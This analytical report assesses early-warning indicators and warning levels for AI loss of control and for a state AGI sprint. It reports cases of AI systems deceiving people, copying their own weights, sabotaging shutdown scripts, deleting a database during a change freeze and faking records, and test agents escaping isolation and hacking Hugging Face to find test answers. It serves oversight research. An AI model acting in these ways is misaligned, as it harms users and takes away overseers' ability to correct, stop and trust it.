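| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing reasoning steps, invented explanations | 4 |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Behaviour that changes with the target | 1 |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission | Different outputs in tests and in real use | 3 |
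| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update | 4 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking tools, access or data beyond what people have allowed | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Failure in new settings, or success by harmful means | 2 |
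| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment through use and feedback | Subtle shifts in truthfulness or reasoning, unlogged changes to a model | 1 |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven indicators have appeared, but they assign no case to unauthorised resource acquisition, although two of their cases would fit. In a test before its release, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and told him that it had a vision impairment. In another experiment, models that expected their developers to replace them occasionally copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, to an outside server. Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the easiest of the seven indicators to monitor, because network connections and permission requests leave records.

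Their most striking case occurred in live use in 2025, when an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion couldn't be undone, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the case as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, and write that the system recognised that people would intervene if they saw the error. The deletion and the fake records are facts, but the motive is an inference, since a system that produces plausible text might also claim by mistake that recovery was impossible.

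All seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems rather than people. That is a serious omission by the drafters' own account, because they distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its constraints, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand decisions over. A ministry that adopted an AI system's recommendations without reading them would trigger none of these indicators. The metric for AI use in high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues proposed for AI companies would be a natural eighth indicator.

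### One act, several indicators

A system that hides a mistake to avoid correction is showing self-preserving behaviour. It is also engaging in deception, because it creates a false belief by omission, and arguably in scheming, because it evades oversight while appearing to behave well. Similarly, a system that talks an employee into sharing a password meets the definitions of both manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition.

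Overlap between indicators can inflate the warning level. On the institute's scale, two indicators in the same system count toward Level 3, and three in a single case count toward Level 4, so one hidden mistake could look like several separate dangers. A simple remedy would be to count an indicator only if it has evidence of its own. In the Replit case, the fake records and the false claim about recovery are good evidence of deception. Nobody has separate evidence that the assistant was protecting itself or pursuing a hidden goal, so the count would fall from three indicators to one.

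Other labels seem wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files. They treat this as goal misgeneralisation, which they define as the *competent* pursuit of the wrong goal, but a tool that learned from flawed public code may have copied the flaws. People also write insecure code, and without their error rate for comparison, the 12% figure is almost useless as an indicator of loss of control.

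### What the experiments can support

Most of the cases come from research. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran experiments in which a shutdown script would interrupt a model in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 trials. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it.

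The model may well have overridden the shutdown simply because the researchers gave it a task and put an obstacle in its way. Even if so, an operator in an emergency still needs the system to stop. The experiment is good evidence that some models will override a shutdown under some conditions, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Laboratory results can also be too reassuring. OpenAI and Apollo Research, another safety research organisation, found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. Other researchers found that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate a vulnerable 2% of users while behaving well with everyone else. If an evaluator tested such a model on 100 randomly chosen users, there would be a 13% chance that none were vulnerable. More likely one or two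 would be, and the evaluator could easily dismiss their conversations as oddities.

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that researchers trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. The example illustrates the idea clearly, but the agent was not a language model, so it falls outside the scope the drafters set.

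### The warning levels

In the institute's scale, "production" means live use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Colour and name | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Green, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
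| 3 | Orange, high | Consistent patterns across several production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; indications becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

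Some evidence fits two levels at once. For example, if four laboratories separately found self-preserving behaviour but no one had seen it in production, the findings would fit Level 1 because they came only from research, and Level 2 because there were several for the same indicator.

The Replit case shows a worse ambiguity. It is an isolated production incident, which supports Level 2. By the institute's own labelling, it also combines three indicators, includes an attempt at concealment and caused measurable harm, which satisfies three of the criteria for Level 4. The correct level depends on whether the semicolons in the criteria mean "and" or "or". If they mean "and", Level 4 also requires widespread incidents, and a failure by one coding assistant does not qualify. If they mean "or", the deletion of a single database was enough to reach Level 4, the red level, in 2025.

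Ritika Verma, one of the drafters, gave a better test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). She said the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can, in theory, still reverse what is happening. The database deletion was quickly contained, so it would stay below Level 4. A revised scale should make reversibility the main criterion for the upper levels and use the number of indicators only as supporting evidence.

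The drafters decline to say which level applies today, saying this was beyond the scope of their research. Their own evidence puts the world at Level 2 or higher when they published the scale, since the Replit incident happened in production. In the Q&A, Mariami Tkeshelashvili also said that some of the behaviours were appearing in production systems, where people often dismissed them as "glitches".

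The drafters had decent reasons not to assign a level. A think tank can't see most developers' records, and the press might have treated "yellow" or "orange" as a forecast of disaster. But trying to assign a level is the quickest way to find out whether the criteria work, and it would have exposed the problem with the semicolons. Officials who adopt the scale will have to assign one anyway, probably knowing less about the cases than the drafters do. A provisional level with a list of reasons would have been more useful than none.

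The scale also doesn't account for how much people use AI. If a company runs ten times as many agents as last year and each misbehaves half as often, incidents rise fivefold, and the company moves toward "widespread production incidents" although its agents have become more reliable. A count of subversion incidents inside a developer would have the same weakness. Officials would need the rate as well as the count. They would also need a time window, because the criteria don't specify when an old incident stops counting or how the level could fall.

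The institute does not assign a specific response to any warning level, but promises later publications on reducing the risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out responses but leaves detection out of scope. For a system that deliberately resists control, the mildest class of responses includes monitoring the system more closely and isolating it. The middle class includes shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. The most severe class includes shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

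Joining the two would take some care, because the institute warns that by Level 4 systems may already be deployed at scale and people may have too little time to contain them. Under the procedure of Dewar and colleagues, a government that needed a year to prepare an orderly shutdown of data centres would have to start preparing at Level 2 or 3, while the evidence was still easy to dispute.

### Apollo's measure of harm

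The institute's scale mostly grades what AI systems do and where they do it. In a study for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) instead sorted outcomes into three categories by *severity* (how many people an event affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
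- A *bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- A *strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and identified 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that American security agencies used in 2011 for a national-level cyberattack on data. All 12 scenarios lie above it, and the least damaging is estimated at about $30 billion. Eight are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues infer that people who write about loss of control don't mean the sort of incident that already happens.

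They therefore class the Replit deletion as a deviation, along with an incident in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. On the institute's scale, the Replit case alone could justify anything from Level 2 to Level 4.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover the database deletion if read literally. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the deletion. Stix and colleagues prefer the narrower reading, partly because the code applies only to risks with a significant effect on the European market.

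Their argument from the literature is weaker. People who write scenarios about loss of control naturally choose catastrophes, so the absence of small events from those scenarios doesn't show where control starts to fail.

Stix and colleagues also had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both dimensions. Their graph therefore has no place for an event that causes little damage but that nobody can stop. An AI system that copied itself across thousands of computers and did nothing else would cause little damage at first, so it would count as a deviation, although for a warning office it might be the most important event of the decade. Officials could fix this by measuring persistence directly, for example as the time between the first attempt to stop a system and the moment it stops.

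It is hard to dispute whether losses exceeded $1.4 billion, and such a high threshold protects governments from raising false alarms. But the damage becomes known only after the event, so the threshold gives almost no lead time. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early signs of something much worse, and that it may be hard to say when control was lost. A government could sensibly record separate readings for behaviour and damage in every incident, because an early warning should score high on behaviour and low on damage.

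Stix and colleagues also think nobody yet knows which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They recommend focusing on things people can observe and change now: where organisations deploy AI systems, what tools they give them, and what they let them do without approval. They call the point at which advanced systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control a *state of vulnerability*. After that, a malfunction could be enough to cause one, even in a system with the right goals. This suggests a different kind of indicator, such as the share of power and water companies that let AI agents change settings without approval. This indicator would give warning before any misbehaviour, and officials could collect it without interpreting an AI system's motives.

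### Deciding before anyone knows who is responsible

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that officials may not know what to do even when a warning sign is clear. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025 with 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts. They played senior advisers to the American president.

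In the first turn of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

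In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation. Players who expected more attacks also leaned toward more aggressive responses.

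The institute's seven indicators would not have helped officials much in telling a loss of control from a state attack. A state that attacked with AI agents would order them to deceive people, acquire access and avoid shutdown, so officials would see the same behaviour either way. They would need signs that are more likely in one case than in the other.

One candidate is whether the attack also hurts the suspected state. In an invented example, officials think there is a 70% chance that a state is responsible and a 30% chance that a rogue AI system is. They then learn that the suspect's own power stations are failing too. They would expect this with probability 0.9 if a rogue system was responsible and 0.2 if the state was. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.5, which raises the chance of a rogue system from 30% to 66%. This does not rule out a state that lost control of its own weapon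 or staged some damage at home.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These responses best suit the lower warning levels, because officials can take them before they have determined who is responsible.

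The exercise had few groups, and only one consisted entirely of current or former officials, so it can't show how a real cabinet would behave. The scenario also ended conveniently, with someone establishing the truth within a week. The exercise is still useful evidence that officials need attribution before they need an exact warning level.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability internally, under reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and entered parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as outside systems. The main model involved was unreleased.

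The incident was larger than people first thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and quoted Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

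The table sets the incident against the institute's criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence for it | Grounds for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: only in controlled evaluations | The agents were taking part in internal tests | They entered another company's live systems |
| Level 2: isolated production incident | Live systems suffered the intrusion | The AI model itself was not in production |
| Level 3: two indicators in one system | Agents acquired unauthorised access and coordinated to get around human control | Poor isolation may explain much of the access |
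| Level 3: greater sophistication or coordination | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | One episode at one company is a weak trend |
| Level 4: three indicators in one case | Agents also chased a test result by means nobody intended, which is goal misgeneralisation | The motive and the method may count as one act |
| Level 4: strategic concealment | The agents used unauthorised channels | They may have used the board for convenience, without meaning to hide |
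| Level 4: undermining safety mechanisms | They got around the controls meant to isolate them | OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests |
| Level 5: corrective measures fail | None in these accounts | OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |

Level 3 seems the best reading because there is separate evidence for unauthorised access and for coordination between agents, and people regained control. Readers could still choose Level 1 based on where the model was running, or Level 4 based on the number of indicators. Under Apollo's taxonomy, the intrusion is a deviation unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion.

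Some evidence supports a wider pattern, which would strengthen the case for Level 3. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. If evaluations count as deployments, similar incidents at two developers look like a consistent pattern. The misconfiguration weakens the case somewhat, because a model that gets out through a gap left by mistake has done less to escape control than one that defeats a working safeguard.

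Gruetzemacher's framework separates *adversarial* incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from *accidental* ones, which arise from structural causes such as many agents coordinating in ways nobody planned. He recommends escalating measures for adversarial incidents and automatic circuit breakers for accidental ones. The Hugging Face incident has features of both. The agents evaded their controls deliberately enough to look adversarial, but only to pass a test, and their mass coordination looks accidental. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Automatic circuit breakers are probably the right first response to such a mixed case because they don't require anyone to judge the agents' intentions.

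The dates matter as much as the level. The table shows when each part of the story happened and when people learned of it.

| What happened | When | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour behind the breach formed at OpenAI | May | OpenAI missed signs, or failed to act on them, weeks before the breach | 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Up to 13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | 16 July for the intrusion, by 29 July for OpenAI's role |
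| Agents collaborated on a message board | July | By 5 August | 5 August |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | July | By 26 August | 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

An official version of this table would also need a column for the date a government learned of each event. The publication date is only a rough substitute, because a developer may brief officials earlier or officials may find out from the newspapers. The gap between the developer's date and the government's date is the lead time that reporting duties could recover.

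OpenAI did not identify its own part in the intrusion until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. If the target had been a water company in a tense week between two nuclear powers, ministers would have been in roughly the same position for those four days as the RAND players in their first turn. The quickest way to settle attribution in such a case would be for every major developer to check its own logs.

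Nobody outside OpenAI has reviewed the weeks before 7 July, the most valuable period for early warning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to look only at 7 to 13 July. Information about the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI's own report. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and the company missed or failed to act on several signs of this.

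The institute's scale would also have made those signs easy to overlook. Until the agents reached outside systems, everything had happened in research and controlled evaluations, so the evidence from OpenAI supported only Level 1 (green, "low"). An analyst could have argued for yellow if several findings concerned the same indicator. But a system that breaks out of its test environment has already defeated one of the controls that make testing safe. If it then reaches the internet, the warning level can rise from green to orange within days, with no change in the system's behaviour.

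## A state sprint toward artificial general intelligence

No government or research group appears to have published a list of indicators for a state sprint, although there is one, open to debate, for loss of control. The closest is an appendix to *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which CSET published to help analysts follow Chinese progress toward broadly capable AI. It lists 31 general signs, such as larger budgets, "black" AI programmes and the disappearance of significant researchers, and 20 research topics to watch.

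The list covers only China and sets no thresholds. Most of its entries would also appear in an ambitious programme that was not sprinting. "Algorithmic advances" and "investment decisions", for example, happen every week. Hannas and colleagues were asking who in China was taking what steps toward general AI, which is a less time-sensitive question than whether a sprint has begun.

By their own account, they were surprised to find in 2021 that Wuhan was becoming a centre for such work. They had earlier come across two state grants to scientists there, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, but had left both out of their totals as outliers. The average grant for similar research was about $115,000. A sprint might well suddenly concentrate money in one place, so anyone watching for a sprint should look at the outliers first.

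Other candidate signs come from a RAND exercise, scenarios of how states might respond to advanced AI, and studies of how inspectors could verify an international AI agreement.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise opens with American intelligence reports that a $200 billion Chinese push to reach AGI within 12 months is already under way. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of the exercise.

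Players take the roles of the president's advisers on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, as in the other exercises in RAND's series. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders have taken part in the series. He counts 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players a session, so six runs probably involved around 80 people.

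Girven has China announce the moonshot, whereas Predd and colleagues have American intelligence report it. This matters for an indicator set because officials would not have to detect a sprint that a government announces, though the announcement might be a bluff. They would learn of a secret decision only through sources that could be wrong.

The players had to judge whether anyone could reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company had really done so, with little means of checking either claim. They also wanted to know whether the first country to get there would keep its advantage, and how long they had to act. Their answers depended partly on what each of them meant by AGI. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some advantage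 over China to reach an understanding with it.

Players in the exercise knew what the other side had decided, which would be the hardest fact to obtain, and they still disagreed about what to do. An indicator set for a sprint would therefore need to cover the sprint's chances of success as well as its existence.

### National projects

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence on the present course would probably cause human extinction. It describes four ways states might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

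| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
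| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals hold each other back by threatening to interfere | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI thinks today's world resembles its Light-Touch scenario and expects governments to become more involved. Officials watching for a sprint would want to detect a shift from Light-Touch to a national project. MIRI's agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how to measure an American lead, but it doesn't list signs of that shift. None of its four scenarios centres on a Chinese national project.

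The Threat of Sabotage scenario requires security at AGI projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. If one state suddenly tightened its security, that could be a sign of a sprint, and it would also weaken the arrangement that restrains both sides.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage thinks it is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety. Good indicators would directly reduce the danger Kreps describes, but they would reduce the one Brundage describes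 mostly by showing leaders that they have less reason to hurry.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that good indicators are scarce because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Such a standard would give governments a new indicator, since a member that stopped following it would need to explain why.

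### The physical signs

A crash programme would need enormous computing power, so chips might accumulate in one place. Hannas and colleagues list concentrations of computing resources among their signs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outside researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and further work would probably reduce the untraced chips to about a million. That would in principle be enough for several secret sites of 100,000 chips, though hiding even one would be difficult.

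Customer demand for AI can explain most large chip purchases. Buyers also stockpile when they expect tighter export controls. A government taking chips from several owners and giving them to one project would be much stronger evidence of a sprint.

New data centres and power plants are easier to see but even harder to interpret. Satellites can spot the construction, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that they probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images can show that a site is running around the clock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that analysts can also estimate how much computing a site does if they know how much electricity it receives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents and social media posts as further sources of evidence. None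 of these methods shows whether the computing serves a national project or a commercial chatbot. Companies are building so many of these sites that a new one is almost no evidence of a state sprint.

It is also easy to reason badly about secret sites. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large military complex could hide an AGI data centre. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government would conceal a covert programme. That is true, so the lack of evidence is about equally likely whether or not there is a programme, and should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that one exists.

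### Laboratories, laws and security

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which the American government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. Laboratories also merge for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money, so a better sign would be rivals ending their separate flagship training runs at a government's request. Formal ownership is a poor test, because a government can direct a company's work without buying it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly says that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

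Emergency powers could have the same effect as a merger. The Defense Production Act lets an American president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to monopolise computing power, which would in practice ban frontier training outside the government's project. But presidents have also used the Act to obtain ventilators and baby formula, so its use alone is weak evidence of a sprint. An order allocating AI computing power would be much stronger evidence. This indicator is less useful for China, where the party can direct companies without emergency legislation, so the absence of such an order there is weak evidence that no sprint is under way.

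A sprint might also bring sudden secrecy, with guards, background checks and staff moving to remote sites. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and data-centre builders, about how to set up and secure such a project. However, companies have other reasons to tighten security, such as spies, thieves and, since the Hugging Face intrusion, their own AI agents. Karl Mueller's paper in the RAND and Perry World House collection suggests that a state might also harden and conceal its AI sites because it feared a preventive attack. This would make it look as if it were sprinting.

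The last candidate sign is that researchers stop publishing or travelling. This can happen without a state sprint, because companies keep results secret for commercial reasons and governments restrict travel to stop rivals from hiring their experts. But a well-known example from nuclear history shows that silence among researchers can be very informative.

### The missing fission papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside trigger. The American journal *Physical Review* printed their report that summer. In early 1942, Flyorov, by then a Soviet air force lieutenant stationed at Voronezh, visited the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found that nobody had, and that papers on fission had all but vanished from the American journals, along with the names of leading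 specialists. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant, was right that American physicists were withholding nuclear research. They had organised a system for holding back sensitive papers after an American paper on a new element, neptunium, alarmed British scientists in June 1940. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter to Stalin contributed to the Soviet bomb programme, and the popular story that it started the programme gives him too much credit. Soviet spies had obtained a secret British study of the bomb in autumn 1941, months before he wrote, and the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Some details of the story also come from recollections decades later.

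The absence of fission papers was informative for three reasons. First, physicists had previously published openly on fission, with roughly a hundred papers in the first year, which gave a clear baseline. When the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results secret, they mocked and ignored him, as Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. Second, Flyorov had specifically predicted that an important result would bring replies. Third, the journals were still printing other physics, so the war had not simply stopped publication.

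The missing papers had a plausible innocent explanation, since many American physicists had moved to radar research. That could explain why particular authors had stopped publishing, but it explained less convincingly why a whole subject had disappeared. A general reader would probably have noticed nothing. Flyorov could interpret the absence because he knew who should have been publishing and on what subject.

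A further drop in publication by the leading American AI companies would be a weak signal, because they have said little for years about how they build their best models. A drop would mean more in China, where companies such as DeepSeek release models for download and publish papers on their methods. If three or four Chinese companies stopped publishing within a few months, and their best-known researchers stopped appearing at conferences, that would be much closer to the disappearance of fission papers that Flyorov noticed.

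The same reasoning can sharpen the other signs. The table gives a loose and a strict version of each. The ratios are rough guesses at the order of magnitude of each version's diagnostic value.

| Loose version | Ratio | Strict version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies buy many more chips | 1 | A government moves chips from several owners to one project | 10 |
| A huge data centre goes up | 1 | A state site uses power on that scale and has no customers | 4 |
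| Two laboratories merge | 1.5 | Rivals end separate flagship training runs at a government's request | 20 |
| Officials discuss emergency powers | 1.5 | A government allocates computing power by order | 15 |
| A company tightens security | 1 | State officers run vetting and security at several laboratories | 4 |
| Researchers publish or travel less | 1.5 | Known researchers at several companies fall silent together | 6 |

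The strict versions of these signs tend to appear later. In RAND's 12-month scenario, a merger in the fourth month would leave eight months for a response. The signs are also not independent, since one government decision could produce several at once.

### China

Chinese leaders have said they want AGI, but their wording has been ambiguous. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for developing a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". China's latest Five-Year Plan is clearer because it treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within increasingly centralised technology planning.

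SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) identifies at least two national programmes that openly aim to reach AGI. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has state backing but has chosen not to build very large language models, according to CSET. Researchers in Wuhan are testing another approach, in which AI learns by interacting with natural environments, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes plans to extend it nationwide. A warning office that counted only large chip clusters might miss programmes like these. But stated goals and unusual research methods could also fit decades of patient work, so they are weak evidence of a sprint.

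The spending looks much less like a sprint. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, a seventh of the annual rate in RAND's hypothetical moonshot, and it also covers areas such as robotics and new materials. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, says that China gained more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across small, often underused clusters. When a ministry funded "AGI" projects after the Politburo's statement, it asked for data centres with 1,024 chips. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the plan for central control over where data centres go also has a mundane explanation, which is that local officials had been wasting money on bad projects.

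ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". If he was right, this is strong evidence against a 12-month sprint, because a government in that much of a hurry would probably take every good chip it could get. The refusal fits a long campaign for self-sufficiency much better.

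The best evidence for a sprint is China's growing restrictions on travel by AI specialists. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for foreign trips, according to Bloomberg's sources (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). China had long imposed such restrictions on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely on staff of private firms. In September, it introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children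 of some AI and chip executives also needed permission (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026).

These curbs are a clear change from a known baseline, but fear of losing people explains them nearly as well as a sprint does. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The curbs also followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta reverse the purchase. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which policy moves between control and growth as China's view of its own position changes, and the curbs may be another turn toward control. The researchers also still seem to work for competing companies, whereas a sprint would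 probably bring some of them together.

Suppose an official puts the chance of a Chinese sprint at 5% and thinks the curbs are three times as likely in a sprint as otherwise. Seeing the curbs should raise her estimate to about 14%, but she should still think it about six times as likely that there is no sprint.

The sceptic won ChinaTalk's debate, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reached a similar conclusion that September. Both came before the wider travel curbs. ChinaTalk had said in advance that a possible sign of a change would be the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. By autumn 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, but there was no public evidence of centralisation.

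### The United States

A Chinese analyst who watched only the physical signs would have more reason to worry than an American one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent about $206 billion on capital investments in 2024, according to ChinaTalk. Not all of it was for AI, but the total is slightly more than the cost of RAND's hypothetical moonshot. American companies also build the largest clusters and openly pursue AGI. A Chinese analyst who set a threshold of $200 billion a year without checking who was spending the money would already have concluded that the United States was sprinting.

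Official language would add to his suspicion. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission, so Beijing could easily read this as more than a think tank's opinion. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race". In 2026, administration officials reportedly talked more about using the Defense Production Act after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. That October, Trump named a head for a Super Intelligence Force.

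A recommendation does not show that a programme exists, and in January 2025 SCSP found no explicitly named national AGI programme in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* complains that no central authority directs the race and that the most prominent researchers work in a few private laboratories. A Lawfare article arguing for an AGI programme modelled on Apollo conceded that one might seem unrealistic while the government was trying to shrink. Advocates of a national project have a reason to stress that none exists, but anyone running a large secret one would have to hide it from the industry that employs most of the experts.

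The Department of War clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of the company's AI. The clash is evidence against a sprint at the time, because a government that already directed the company would have had little need for a public quarrel. But officials may have concluded from it that their existing powers were too weak, and a sprint would be one reason to seek stronger ones.

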